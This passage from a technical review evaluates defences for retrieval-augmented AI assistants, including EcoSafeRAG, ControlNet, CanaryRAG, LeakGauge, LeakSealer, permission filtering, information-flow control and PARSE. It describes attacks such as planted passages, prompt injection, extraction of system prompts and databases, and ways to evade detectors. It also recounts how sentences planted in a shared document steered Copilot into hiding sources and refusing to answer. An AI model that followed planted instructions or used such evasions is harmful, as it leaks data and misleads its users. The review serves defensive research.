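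The program retrieves 100 passages, splits them into sentences, and treats the rest of each sentence's passage as its context. It selects as candidates the sentences whose similarity to the question is at least a set fraction of the highest similarity in the batch. It then clusters the candidates' contexts with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points when enough of them lie within a distance ε of one another and treats isolated points as noise.

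Honest passages by different writers should surround similar answers with different text, whereas planted passages that a language model wrote from one template should surround them with similar text. If the surrounding text varies too little, the program rejects all the candidates. When it rejects a sentence, it also discards the rest of that passage.

A single planted passage has no similar passages to cluster with, so DBSCAN would treat it as noise. The researchers therefore add invented manipulative texts, such as emotional blackmail and orders to override instructions, as bait. They repeat each kind four times so that the bait forms its own clusters. If a candidate's context falls into one of these clusters, the program rejects it.

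Another rule rejects any sentence whose similarity to the question is at least 0.92. PoisonedRAG's black-box version starts each planted passage with a copy of the target question, and the researchers say this rule alone is highly effective against this attack. Among about 110,000 sentences from clean passages in three public collections, only ten exceeded the limit.

EcoSafeRAG could raise more false alarms on an internal database. The pump maker has a page of common questions, and a technician may type one of them almost word for word. EcoSafeRAG could then discard the entry that answers it. The rule would also be less effective against the hostile customer, who doesn't know how the technician will word the question and so can't copy it into a note.

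The tests used three language models and 100 questions from each of three collections. No attack succeeded more than 3% of the time, with either one or five planted passages per question. The first stage of TrustRAG, an earlier defence that clusters whole passages, depends much more on the number of planted passages. In one set of tests against that stage, a simple injected command succeeded 3% of the time with five planted passages and 66% of the time with one.

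Answer accuracy also rose when there was no attack, from 39% to 63% on one collection with the language model Vicuna. The gain came from splitting the passages and selecting the most relevant sentences. These steps alone gave 65%, so the security check lowered accuracy by about two points. Selecting sentences also shortens the prompt by 48% to 80%, which keeps the response time to about 1.2 times that of an ordinary system.

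The evidence for the bait is narrower. With the 0.92 rule switched off, the bait reduced the success of a single injected command from 35% to 0%. One of the four kinds of bait is an order to override instructions, so it closely resembled the attack. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their bait relies on known attack patterns and needs updating as attacks change. If the customer writes one note by hand in an engineer's style, its surroundings may match neither a template nor the bait.

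The program could also make the opposite error and flag legitimate company documents. Two pages from the same manual often have nearly identical warnings and headings around different facts, and this similarity may look like the uniformity of planted text. The distance ε determines how easily the program treats contexts as similar. Accuracy fell sharply when ε rose above 0.6, and the researchers say the best value currently has to be found separately for each dataset.

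### A comparison with passages known to be good

*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) proposes a method that requires passages the operator already trusts, but not examples of attacks or several similar planted documents. A language model summarises different combinations of the trusted passages, and the program takes three measurements for each summary: the activations in the model's last layer, an embedding of the summary, and a score called TokenSAR, which estimates how uncertain the model was about its wording.

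The model then summarises a set that includes the suspect passages. The program compares the new measurements with the trusted ones using Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, and flags the set if any of the three measurements is an outlier. The method assumes that a planted passage will either change the summary noticeably or make the model less certain, for example because the passage contradicts the others.

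Levi tried this on 100 questions with passages from PoisonedRAG. Each set contained five passages, which Levi replaced with planted ones, one at a time, until most were planted. The method missed 486 of the 2,496 sets with at least one planted passage, a recall of about 80.5%. It missed the same number when the model answered the target question instead of writing a summary. Levi concludes that a defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting, but the trusted passages in each comparison were about that question, so the defender would still need reliable material on the right topic.

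By the reported counts, TokenSAR flagged all 2,010 sets that the method caught, so the other two measurements did not improve recall, although Levi describes the three as complementary. A future version could be simpler if it used only TokenSAR, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its internal activations.

The study is preliminary and does not measure false positives. A program that flagged four-fifths of all sets at random would have about the same recall, so the result doesn't yet show that the method can separate planted passages from legitimate ones. Legitimate updates would probably cause false alarms. If the pump maker lowers the pressure limit for a valve, the new bulletin will contradict the old manual just as a planted note would.

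## Detectors that use the user's role or the model's own reactions

A detector can distinguish the doctor's request for the hospital's revenue from the finance officer's only if it has information about who is asking. ControlNet, the firewall that example comes from, gets this information from past questions by people in each role. Three other designs monitor the running system instead of using the role. One checks whether an answer copies the retrieved passages, another measures how the model reacts to a request before answering it, and the third compares new conversations with old ones.

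### A reference for each role

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces an activation vector, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the text at that stage. Prompts on similar subjects tend to produce similar vectors. To set up ControlNet, an operator collects legitimate queries from each role, with their accompanying documents, and runs them through the model. The resulting vectors become that role's anchors.

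When someone in that role submits a query q, the program compares its activation vector a(q) with the anchors a₁, …, aₙ from the same layer. Yao and colleagues call the result the Activation Shift Index:

ASI(q) = ‖a(q) − a₁‖² + … + ‖a(q) − aₙ‖²,

where ‖…‖ is the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. The query passes if its score is no higher than a threshold τ.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers. The doctors' anchors are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the finance officers' are (7, 7), (8, 6) and (6, 5). A question about revenue with the vector (7, 6) scores 127 against the doctors' anchors and 4 against the finance officers'. If τ is 20, a finance officer who asks it gets an answer, but a doctor who uses the same words doesn't.

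The score equals n times the squared distance between the query and the average anchor, plus a constant. Each role's permitted region is therefore a ball around the average anchor, which suits a role with one kind of work. A head nurse who asks about both patients and staff rosters would have two groups of anchors with the average between them, and many of her ordinary questions might lie far from that average.

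ControlNet infers permissions from users' usual queries instead of checking the permissions the hospital has actually set. A doctor who takes on a new duty may therefore set off false alarms. The system may also miss a doctor who looks up a colleague's patient out of curiosity, because the question itself is typical. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls access by topic and can't filter finer details. Anchors from past use could also include misuse that nobody noticed at the time.

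After flagging a query, ControlNet can steer the model instead of blocking the request. A small additional network, ProNet, calculates a correction g(x) for the user's role, and the program adds it to the activation vector h at selected layers:

h ← h + ε · g(x),

where ε sets the strength of the correction. The original model stays unchanged. Training adjusts ProNet to lower two quantities together, the ASI and the model's error in predicting text. The aim is to pull unusual queries back towards the role's anchors without spoiling the model's answers.

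Yao and colleagues tested ControlNet with three language models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral). Three of their four datasets are public. MS MARCO has web-search questions, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FinQA has questions about company accounts. The researchers built the fourth, MedicalSys, with local hospitals. It contains over 20,000 samples for four roles: medical practitioners, financial accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. In the attacks on MedicalSys, someone in one role asks for another role's information. For example, a human resources manager asks about a patient's symptoms. The table gives the range of results across models and datasets.

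| Attack | AUROC | Inputs classified correctly, % |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system prompt | 0.950–0.985 | 94.9–98.5 |
| Extracting private data by command | 0.984–0.996 | 99.0–99.6 |
| Asking for another role's information | 0.909–0.915 | 67.0–72.3 |
| Knowledge poisoning | 0.915–0.997 | 85.8–99.7 |
| Hijacking a conversation with planted text | 0.967–0.999 | 92.4–99.7 |

The paper's headline AUROC of 0.909 comes from the only test that depends on roles. In that test, ControlNet classified barely two-thirds of the inputs correctly with two of the models. Yao and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the similar subject matter of the four roles. That can't be the whole explanation, because an AUROC of 0.909 implies that some threshold would classify at least 78% of inputs correctly, whatever the share of attacks. If both figures come from the same scores, the threshold was badly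 placed. A hospital could also choose a bad threshold, so its accuracy may be closer to the lower figure.

The high scores for knowledge poisoning come from a version of the attack that is easy to detect. The researchers combined sentences that resembled the user's question with items from a collection of fake news. Fake news stands out much more among company accounts than a wrong pressure limit would in a service manual.

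ControlNet worked better with early layers than with late ones. In one test with Llama 3, the AUROC for detecting attempts to extract the system prompt was 0.99 at the first layer and 0.94 at the last. Early layers stay close to the wording of the input, so ControlNet may mostly be recognising vocabulary and topic. An ordinary text classifier trained on each role's past questions might do nearly as well without access to the model's internals. Yao and colleagues compared ControlNet only with three general defences against prompt injection, and the scores in that comparison match those for detecting system prompt extraction, not those for detecting role violations.

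The researchers also tested replacing five words in each query with synonyms. The AUROC for role violations hardly changed, presumably because the topic stayed the same, but it fell by more than 0.1 for commands to reveal private data.

To measure how steering affects ordinary answers, Yao and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer by the meaning of their words. Recall is the share of the reference's meaning that the answer covers. Steering lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.79 on FinQA and from 0.88 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, but recall stayed at 0.86 on MS MARCO. Precision rose on the first two datasets, so F1 fell by only 0.01 or 0.02. Answers to accounting questions may therefore leave out more than the small change in F1 suggests. Yao and colleagues do not report how often steering prevents a leak.

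The pump maker could use ControlNet only with a model that it runs itself, because commercial services don't normally give customers access to activations. It would also need enough legitimate questions from every role (the tests used between 200 and 2,000 anchors) and a trained correction for each role. The detector would then use the asker's role, the query and the retrieved documents. ControlNet is best suited to catching a contractor with a valid login who asks about subjects that contractors normally don't.

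### Random strings that should stay out of the answer

A contractor who orders the assistant to repeat its context wants exact copies of the passages. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for such copying. The idea comes from software security, where programs keep a known value, called a canary, next to protected memory. An attack that overruns the memory changes the canary, which reveals the attack.

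Their system, CanaryRAG, inserts random strings into the retrieved passages before the model receives them, usually at the start of each sentence. These canaries have no meaning, so a normal answer leaves them out, while a copied passage brings them along. The program then runs two processes at once:

- The target path answers the user's question and should never output a canary. The program checks each piece of the answer before releasing it and stops at the first canary.
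- The oracle path gives a second language model one of the retrieved passages and the user's query, wrapped in an instruction to copy the passage. This path should output the canaries, with normally at most one missing. Users never receive its output.

The oracle path is meant to catch contractors who know about the canaries. They might tell the assistant to leave out strange strings, or to encode its answer so that a search for the canaries fails. The same instruction also reaches the oracle path and disrupts the copying there.

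| Canaries in the target path | Canaries in the oracle path | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | Normal use |
| Present | Present | The answer copies the passages |
| Absent | Missing | The query suppresses or disguises copied text |
| Present | Missing | Copying, with an attempt to disguise it |

In normal use, then, the two paths give opposite results, and any other combination counts as an attack.

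The researchers tested CanaryRAG on three assistants with 500 passages each, against two automated extraction attacks that adapt their queries to earlier answers. Each attack had up to 1,500 attempts and began with ten prompts on the database's subject. The table gives the percentage of passages recovered. One of the other defences summarises passages before the model answers. RAGFort separates topics in the search index and restricts what the model writes.

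| Database and attack | No defence | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations, Pirates | 97.4 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| Medical consultations, RAG-Thief | 73.4 | 65.4 | 37.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia, Pirates | 78.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6 | 10.4 | 37.0 | 8.8 |
| Biomedical texts, Pirates | 71.0 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
| Biomedical texts, RAG-Thief | 63.4 | 29.4 | 38.0 | 0.2 |

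CanaryRAG reduced recovery by about 96% on average, even though the test let attackers continue after every alarm, when a real operator could suspend the account.

The oracle path raised recall only from 98.2% to 99.2% against attackers who ignored the canaries, but it helped much more against attackers who tried to evade detection. These attackers placed the malicious request after an innocent one. Recall rose from 51.8% to 94.1% when the query also told the model to suppress the canaries, and from 23.4% to 95.6% when it asked for disguised output.

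False-positive rates were between 0.08% and 0.15%. At the higher rate, the pump maker would get about 15 false alarms a month, compared with about 300 at a rate of 3%. Answer quality barely changed. The second path nearly doubles the computation, but it runs alongside the first, so users wait hardly any longer.

These rates might be higher in a company where people need exact wording. A technician who asks for the full text of a safety warning wants a verbatim copy, which could contain canaries. A request for an answer in French might disrupt the oracle path, because translation is one of the disguises the path is meant to expose. Xie and colleagues argue that legitimate verbatim quotation mostly concerns public material such as laws, which needs no protection. That is doubtful for a manufacturer whose staff work from confidential manuals.

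Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of queries. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 0.15%, the chance of three or more in 100 harmless queries is about 0.05%. But false alarms cluster if a user's job involves the kind of query that triggers them, so a technician who regularly asks for exact warnings could reach the limit in a morning.

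CanaryRAG also does not detect several of the attacks that avoid suspicious wording. A contractor who asks for one pressure limit at a time gets paraphrased answers that contain no canaries, and the oracle path copies its passage as usual. The researchers exclude such questions because asking them is an inefficient way to reconstruct a whole database. Their measure of recovery counts only near-copies, so it would miss most of what a paraphrase reveals. They also exclude membership inference.

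CanaryRAG uses only two parts of the deployment context, the query and the retrieved passages. It is meant to stop people from copying the database in bulk, so it treats a payroll clerk and a contractor alike.

### How the protected model reacts to a request

Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard examine a query without involving the model that will answer it. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead measure the protected model's own reaction. Their detector, LeakGauge, places a fixed sentence after the complete prompt: "Based on the above, I will give the RAG contexts." The model calculates how probable each word of this sentence is as a continuation of the prompt, without generating it. The sentence is an odd continuation of a question about travel claims, but it fits much better after an order to repeat the passages.

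If x is the prompt and z₁, …, z_T are the tokens of the added sentence, LeakGauge records

ℓ_t = log P(z_t | x, z₁, …, z_{t−1})

for each token. A classifier with fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, trained on labelled attacks and harmless queries, converts the list ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T into a risk score. Common software for running language models already supplies these probabilities, so the operator doesn't need the activations that ControlNet uses. A company that rents its model would still depend on the provider to return them. The model can reuse its work on the prompt when it answers, and in one set-up the check added about 10 milliseconds.

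The researchers tested LeakGauge on 11 language models, from 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. For the RAG tests, they trained it on passages from Wikipedia and a financial collection, then tested it on emails, medical documents and scientific claims, with attack templates absent from the training data. AUROC ranged from 0.965 to 0.999, and recall at a 5% false-positive rate ranged from 94.6% to 99.8%. A version that used the opening words of the protected text instead of the fixed sentence did worse on every model.

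The fixed sentence has to describe the attack. On system prompts, replacing it with an invitation to plan a weekend trip lowered AUROC by 0.178 on average. In one model, Zhang and colleagues shifted the activations in a direction associated with successful leaks. The risk score and the amount of leaked text generally rose, and both fell when the researchers shifted the activations the other way. This suggests that the score partly reflects the model's tendency to leak, not only the words in the query.

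The researchers compared LeakGauge with other detectors on attacks on system prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the protected model. They trained or configured LeakGauge on one collection of attacks and tested it on another. The table includes two detectors that use the protected model's attention patterns or other internal states.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives, % | Best F1 | Added time, ms |
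|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, as released | 0.838 | 33.3 | 0.866 | 5 |
| Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned | 0.927 | 85.4 | 0.870 | 5 |
| PIGuard, as released | 0.921 | 66.7 | 0.870 | 1 |
| PIGuard, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 87.2 | 0.858 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | – | – | 0.932 | 2,155 |
| Attention patterns | 0.985 | 93.1 | 0.972 | 46 |
| Internal states | 0.995 | 94.7 | 0.987 | 71 |
| LeakGauge | 0.996 | 96.3 | 0.983 | 10 |

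LeakGauge's recall is 63 percentage points higher than that of the released version of Prompt Guard 2. Fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on the same kind of attack closed 52 points of that gap, so most of LeakGauge's lead came from training for the task, and the protected model's reaction accounts for at most the remaining 11 points. The judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so the researchers couldn't calculate its AUROC. The judge's two-second response time includes contacting an outside service, so the speed comparison is uneven.

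This comparison covers only attempts to extract system prompts, so it doesn't show how well Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard would detect attempts to extract retrieved passages. It also tested all the detectors on attacks that contain some kind of command to disclose text. A contractor's question about one valve contains no such command, so there is no reason to expect the model to assign the added sentence a higher probability after it.

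Zhang and colleagues also wrote 550 harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as one that supplies an email and asks the assistant to keep its exact wording. Using the standard sentence, LeakGauge flagged 5.6% of these on Llama 3.1 8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. A sentence about the user's intention ("The user asks me to reproduce the system prompt") lowered the rate to 9.6% on GLM-5.2 but raised it to 8.9% on Llama. An operator would have to test several sentences on its own model before choosing one.

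An attacker who can examine both the model and the detector can evade LeakGauge. The researchers optimised meaningless text at the end of each query to cause a leak and lower the risk score. LeakGauge then caught 8.0% of the successful leaks, down from 78.2% when the attacker ignored the detector. With a second sentence added, it caught 97.6% when the attacker didn't know about that sentence and 75.5% when the attacker knew both. The pump maker's contractor can't examine the model or the detector, although someone could practise on a public copy of the same model.

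The same method may help against indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is the customer who planted the ticket note. A separately trained classifier, with an added sentence about obeying the document instead of the user, reached an AUROC of 0.971 on BIPIA. It was trained on emails and question-answering passages and tested on code, tables and abstracts. Zhang and colleagues call this result preliminary.

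LeakGauge has access to more of the deployment context than a query filter, because the model calculates the probabilities from the system prompt, the passages and the query together. LeakGauge does not use the user's role. It is unclear how much the passages contribute, but results hardly changed when they came from unfamiliar collections, which suggests that most of the signal comes from the query as the model interprets it.

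### Learning from past conversations

Some leaks are easier to recognise in the answer than in the question. For example, the answer to a harmless-looking question about an invoice may include a customer's home address. *LEAKSEALER* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that judges each question together with its answer and learns from the deployment's own records what a leak looks like.

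LeakSealer converts each past question and answer into an embedding, shortens it and groups similar conversations into clusters. A person then reviews a few representatives of each cluster, along with any conversations that fit no cluster, and labels them safe or malicious. The program gives every conversation in a cluster the label of its representatives and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. In one public collection of 10,166 chatbot conversations, a single cluster held 2,048 prompts about personal information, so reviewing only representatives can save a lot of work. When users' habits change, the operator clusters the recent conversations and repeats the review.

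No suitable dataset existed for leaks of personal information from RAG systems, so Panebianco and colleagues made one with 1,048 conversations. The assistant's database contained invented emails, invoices, prescriptions, manuals, datasheets and scholarship rankings. A person labelled each answer by whether it disclosed information without authorisation. The researchers trained LeakSealer on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

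| Detector | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 88 | 95 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 87 | 59 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 8B as a judge | 60 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91 | 31 | 0.46 |

The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.97 for LeakSealer and 0.84 for Llama Guard 3. LeakSealer had the advantage of training on conversations from the same system, as it would when used by an operator. But because the data were split at random, similar conversations about the same documents probably appear in both the training and test sets, so the result doesn't show how well LeakSealer would recognise a new kind of leak. Llama Guard 3 is also a weak baseline because it is a classifier for harmful content.

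LeakSealer's precision would be much lower than 88% at the pump maker. The reported figures imply that about half the test conversations were leaks and that LeakSealer flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the pump maker would get about 1,300 false alarms a month, compared with ten real attacks.

LeakSealer had the best F1 for detecting harmful content in the public chatbot conversations, 0.72 against 0.61 for the next best detectors. On a smaller collection from OpenAI it scored 0.74, behind Llama Guard 3 and two of the judges. Panebianco and colleagues suggest that LeakSealer needs more data than the smaller collection provides.

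The labelling shortcut also introduces errors. When the researchers gave each cluster in the personal-information dataset the label of its representatives, 75% of the conversations got the right label. An operator that used this shortcut could therefore train its classifier on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. The operator would also have to keep past conversations, including any that leaked personal data, and a new assistant has none to learn from.

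LeakSealer uses two parts of the deployment context, the application's history and the database contents that appear in the application's answers. It targets users who extract personal data or try to get harmful answers. Because it checks the answer, it could catch a leak that followed an innocent question. But the classifier receives no information about the user, so it can't account for whether the user was entitled to the answer.

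## The case for limiting access and data flow instead of relying on detection

A hospital could keep its accounts from doctors without judging their questions. If the search skips every document that doctors may not read, the model never receives the accounts, so no wording can make it reveal them. A detector estimates whether a request is improper, and some of its estimates will be wrong. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls detectors heuristic and concludes that they can't give deterministic guarantees. Persistent attackers benefit most from these errors. If a detector catches 99% of attempts, each independently of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

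Many guards are language models, so an attacker who can trick the assistant may also be able to trick its guard, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues. A guard also has to be fast, which usually means using a less capable model, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the assistant can solve and the guard can't. A guard as capable as the assistant would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares guards to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on a website but don't remove the need to fix the site.

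*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that permits or denies access to a document before the model receives it. The gate applies fixed rules about roles and relationships, and never reads the request. A hospital could use such a rule to give doctors only their own patients' records. This would stop a doctor from looking up another doctor's patient out of curiosity, which ControlNet may miss because it compares a query with the usual topics for a role.

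### Filtering before the search

In permission filtering before retrieval, the search ranks only what the user may read. For a user in role r and a database D, the system keeps

TopK(score(q, d)) over all d in Dᵣ, where Dᵣ = {d ∈ D : r may read d}.

Filtering also defeats membership inference on forbidden documents if each document's score doesn't depend on the other documents, because the answer is then the same whether or not the forbidden ones exist. The contractor with the draft settlement could ask all 30 questions and do no better than guessing. A cache shared between users would weaken this guarantee, as would word weights calculated over the whole database.

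According to *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026), RAG systems commonly rely on permission labels attached to each passage, on separate indexes for different groups, or on a gateway that checks authorisation outside the vector database. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three places for the check:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permission labels, checked during the search | Most vector databases support it | A change of policy affects every labelled passage |
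| A separate index for each group | Strongest isolation | Storage and complexity grow with the number of groups |
| A filter between the search and the model | Easiest to build | If the filter fails, nothing else protects the passage |

Filtering after the search can also leave the model with too little material. If a technician's search returns two payroll records and one paragraph of the travel policy, the filter removes the records and the model gets one passage instead of three. The response time may also reveal something about the removed records. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attacks on ordinary databases that run a query on all the data and then remove what the user isn't allowed to see. A legitimate user can recover some of the hidden data by timing the query or examining the response.

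*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites one study in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. Those passages need not leak to the user, because a working filter still removes them before the model reads them. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested assistants' stored memories, supports this reading. Searching without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts, while filtering either before or after ranking let none through.

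In that test, filtering before the search also found more of the material that users were entitled to see than the unrestricted search did, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places among the results. Filtering after the search found just as much, but the test had too few forbidden items to fill the 20 results that the filter worked with.

The guarantee holds only if documents are labelled correctly. When Liu and colleagues removed the labels from 12.5% of documents in a system that treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone, the model copied protected text verbatim in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as forbidden would prevent this but hide from staff some files they are allowed to see. Replacing the labels with a model's judgement may not help. In one study in the survey, an AI filter that inferred what each role should receive had an F1 of 0.89,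 compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

### How Copilot's access worked against its users

An assistant that searches on behalf of a whole company usually has wider access than any one employee. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if someone with fewer permissions can trick it into misusing its own. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed how an employee could do this to Copilot for Microsoft 365 by writing a document and sharing it with colleagues on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

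In their example, a saleswoman wrote a false sales report that contradicted her manager's genuine one. When a director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, so the director could see that something was wrong. The researchers then added a sentence to the false report claiming that it took priority over all others, and Copilot used only that report. Another sentence made Copilot leave out the link to the source. A third, marking the report confidential, made Copilot refuse to answer questions about sales, even though the genuine report was still available. The attacker needed no access to the victim's other files.

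No one broke a permission rule in these attacks. The director was allowed to read both reports, so a permission filter would have passed both to the model.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also found that Copilot could still answer from its index for an average of 164 seconds after they deleted a genuine document, and 183 seconds after they deleted the relevant text but kept the document. They warn that if someone shares a confidential file by mistake and quickly withdraws access, Copilot may still reveal its contents, though they did not measure the delay after access is withdrawn. Their results describe Copilot as it was in 2024, and Microsoft may have changed it since. Operators of similar systems can reduce the risk by checking current permissions when a user asks a question, instead of relying on permissions copied into the index earlier.

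### Tracking data after retrieval

Information-flow control applies once the model has a passage. It uses two kinds of label, as *SPA* (2026) explains. A confidentiality label records how sensitive data is, so the system can keep it from unauthorised recipients. An integrity label records how trustworthy data is, so the system can stop unreliable text from influencing important actions.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks each action against the result. If a confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers, the combined label is

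readers(d₁, …, dₖ) = readers(d₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₖ),

and the combined data is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. Suppose the pump maker's assistant reads a payroll record, which only payroll clerks may see, and a customer's ticket note, which all staff may see but nobody has checked. The system may show the answer to a payroll clerk. It may not email the answer to the customer, and it may not change an employee's bank details, because the note could have prompted the change. A rule like this should also have contained EchoLeak, provided that the software treated links and images as ways for data to leave.

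The rules don't depend on recognising the attack, but they also restrict harmless work. A note asking for a replacement seal is as untrusted as one with a planted command, so the assistant may be unable to order the seal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that assistants may legitimately need to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information. Deciding how finely to label the text is also hard, because a language model mixes everything in its prompt.

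*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in FIDES's guarantee, which covers the data in an output but not what the assistant's choice of action reveals. For example, an attacker might get an assistant to send out a public price list only if a certain employee earns more than a set amount. The list contains no secret, but receiving it tells the attacker that the salary is above that amount. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which presents a rival system, objects that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. That is hard to reconcile with *SPA*'s account, in which FIDES checks every tool call and blocks those that violate the policy.

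Operators can apply the same idea more simply. Red Hat describes a rule that an assistant should never have all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. Another design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted text and may return only fixed types of data, such as a part number and a date, and the second acts on that data. This stops a command in a ticket note from reaching the second model, but it also blocks legitimate free text, such as an engineer's description of an unusual noise.

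### Rewriting what the model reads

An operator can also change the text before the model reads it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested several simple ways to protect a model from planted text written in the style of its host document. Spotlighting puts markers around the document to label it as untrusted. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document. Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the document in neutral language. The test used synthetic documents and the same 45 tasks as Pai's study of detectors.

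In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) repeated the comparison with 122 tasks based on company filings, regulations, research abstracts and reports on software failures. The table shows how often, in percent, the model followed the camouflaged instructions and, for the real documents, how often it completed the user's task.

| Defence | Haiku 4.5, synthetic | Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic | Gemini 2.0 Flash, synthetic | Haiku 4.5, real | Tasks completed, real |
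|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 25.4 | 91.8 |
| Spotlighting | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 92.6 |
| Sandwiching | 8.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 91.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 24.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1 | 24.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 64.8 |
| PARSE | – | – | – | 15.6 | 86.9 |

Paraphrasing was clearly the best defence on synthetic documents, but on real ones it prevented only one of 31 successful attacks. Pai attributes this to real documents being longer and denser. Length can't explain much of the difference, because Pai cut the real documents to 500 words and the synthetic ones have 200 to 400. The two tests also used different payloads, so the documents may not be the cause. Payloads or scoring can change the results a great deal. In Pai's study of detectors, Gemini followed 65.9% of camouflaged payloads on the same 45 tasks, compared with 21.1% here.

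Paraphrasing also removed information that users needed. In one company filing, it reduced a sentence with six numbers on sales growth to a statement that growth had been substantial. A service manual would be useless if paraphrasing replaced a valve's pressure limit with a similarly vague description.

PARSE is meant to avoid this loss. It processes each document once, before anyone asks a question:

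1. A language model identifies the document's field and scores how strongly the document gives instructions or recommendations, from 0 to 1. Documents below 0.5 get an ordinary paraphrase and skip the remaining steps.
2. The model scores each sentence for how likely it is to be an injection, and makes a list of the document's facts.
3. A second model rewrites the document. It neutralises sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly edits those between 0.3 and 0.6, and leaves the rest alone. Every listed fact must survive.
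4. The first model checks that the facts are still there. If any are missing, the second model tries once more.

Despite its name, PARSE ("provenance-aware retrieval sanitization") applies the same rules to passages from every source. Its "provenance trace" is a record of the scores and facts, kept for auditing. PARSE therefore still depends on a detector, although a false alarm leads to a rewritten sentence instead of a blocked document. The detector's average score was 0.019 for legitimate sentences and 0.406 for planted ones, but only 42.2% of the planted sentences reached the 0.6 needed for heavy rewriting.

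On real documents, PARSE reduced successful attacks from 31 to 19, but it also reduced completed tasks from 112 to 106. The reduction in attacks is not statistically significant after correction for the test's seven comparisons (p = 0.014, against a threshold of 0.0071). PARSE costs about $0.01 per document. Spotlighting costs almost nothing, allowed only four more successful attacks than PARSE, and did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

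PARSE also sent 59% of the documents to ordinary paraphrasing, which had shown no clear benefit. Pai acknowledges this problem and describes two untested ways for an attacker to exploit the design. The attacker could write in a less directive style to get the weaker treatment, or present an instruction as a fact, which PARSE would then preserve. A false pressure limit already looks like a fact, so the attacker wouldn't need to disguise it.

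Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, rewrite passages after retrieval, when the question is known. Their aim is to stop users from extracting the database. A small model drafts an answer y from the query q and the retrieved text c. The program picks three phrases that received the most attention during drafting, removes each in turn, and measures how much harder the draft becomes to predict. If c′ is the text without a given phrase and L is the model's prediction error, the phrase's importance is

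|L(c, q, y) − L(c′, q, y)|.

A larger language model then writes a few short facts about the most important phrase, and the assistant receives only these facts. In one example, a user asks who made a component of the James Webb Space Telescope. The program selects "Ball Aerospace", and the assistant gets one sentence about that company's work. When the same question ends with a command to print the context, the program selects "space telescope" instead, and the assistant can reveal only a general description.

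The next table shows the share of passages that attackers recovered and the quality of ordinary answers. ROUGE-L measures quality from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference answer. Each cell gives three figures, for general questions, questions that require several facts, and medical conversations.

| What the assistant receives | Passages recovered, % | ROUGE-L |
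|---|---|---|
| No passages | – | 0.052 / 0.067 / 0.113 |
| Original passages | 70.8 / 21.5 / 43.5 | 0.141 / 0.593 / 0.136 |
| Paraphrased passages | 39.9 / 10.6 / 26.8 | 0.139 / 0.498 / 0.119 |
| Facts about a random keyword | 20.7 / 5.9 / 17.5 | 0.063 / 0.070 / 0.121 |
| Facts chosen by KFS-RAG | 21.0 / 5.6 / 16.4 | 0.140 / 0.474 / 0.127 |

Facts about a random keyword leaked about as little as the facts chosen by KFS-RAG, so the protection comes mainly from giving the assistant less text. Choosing the right keyword preserves the quality of the answers. This works well for general questions, but ROUGE-L falls by a fifth when an answer needs several facts. The medical scores are weak evidence either way, because the assistant did almost as well with no passages.

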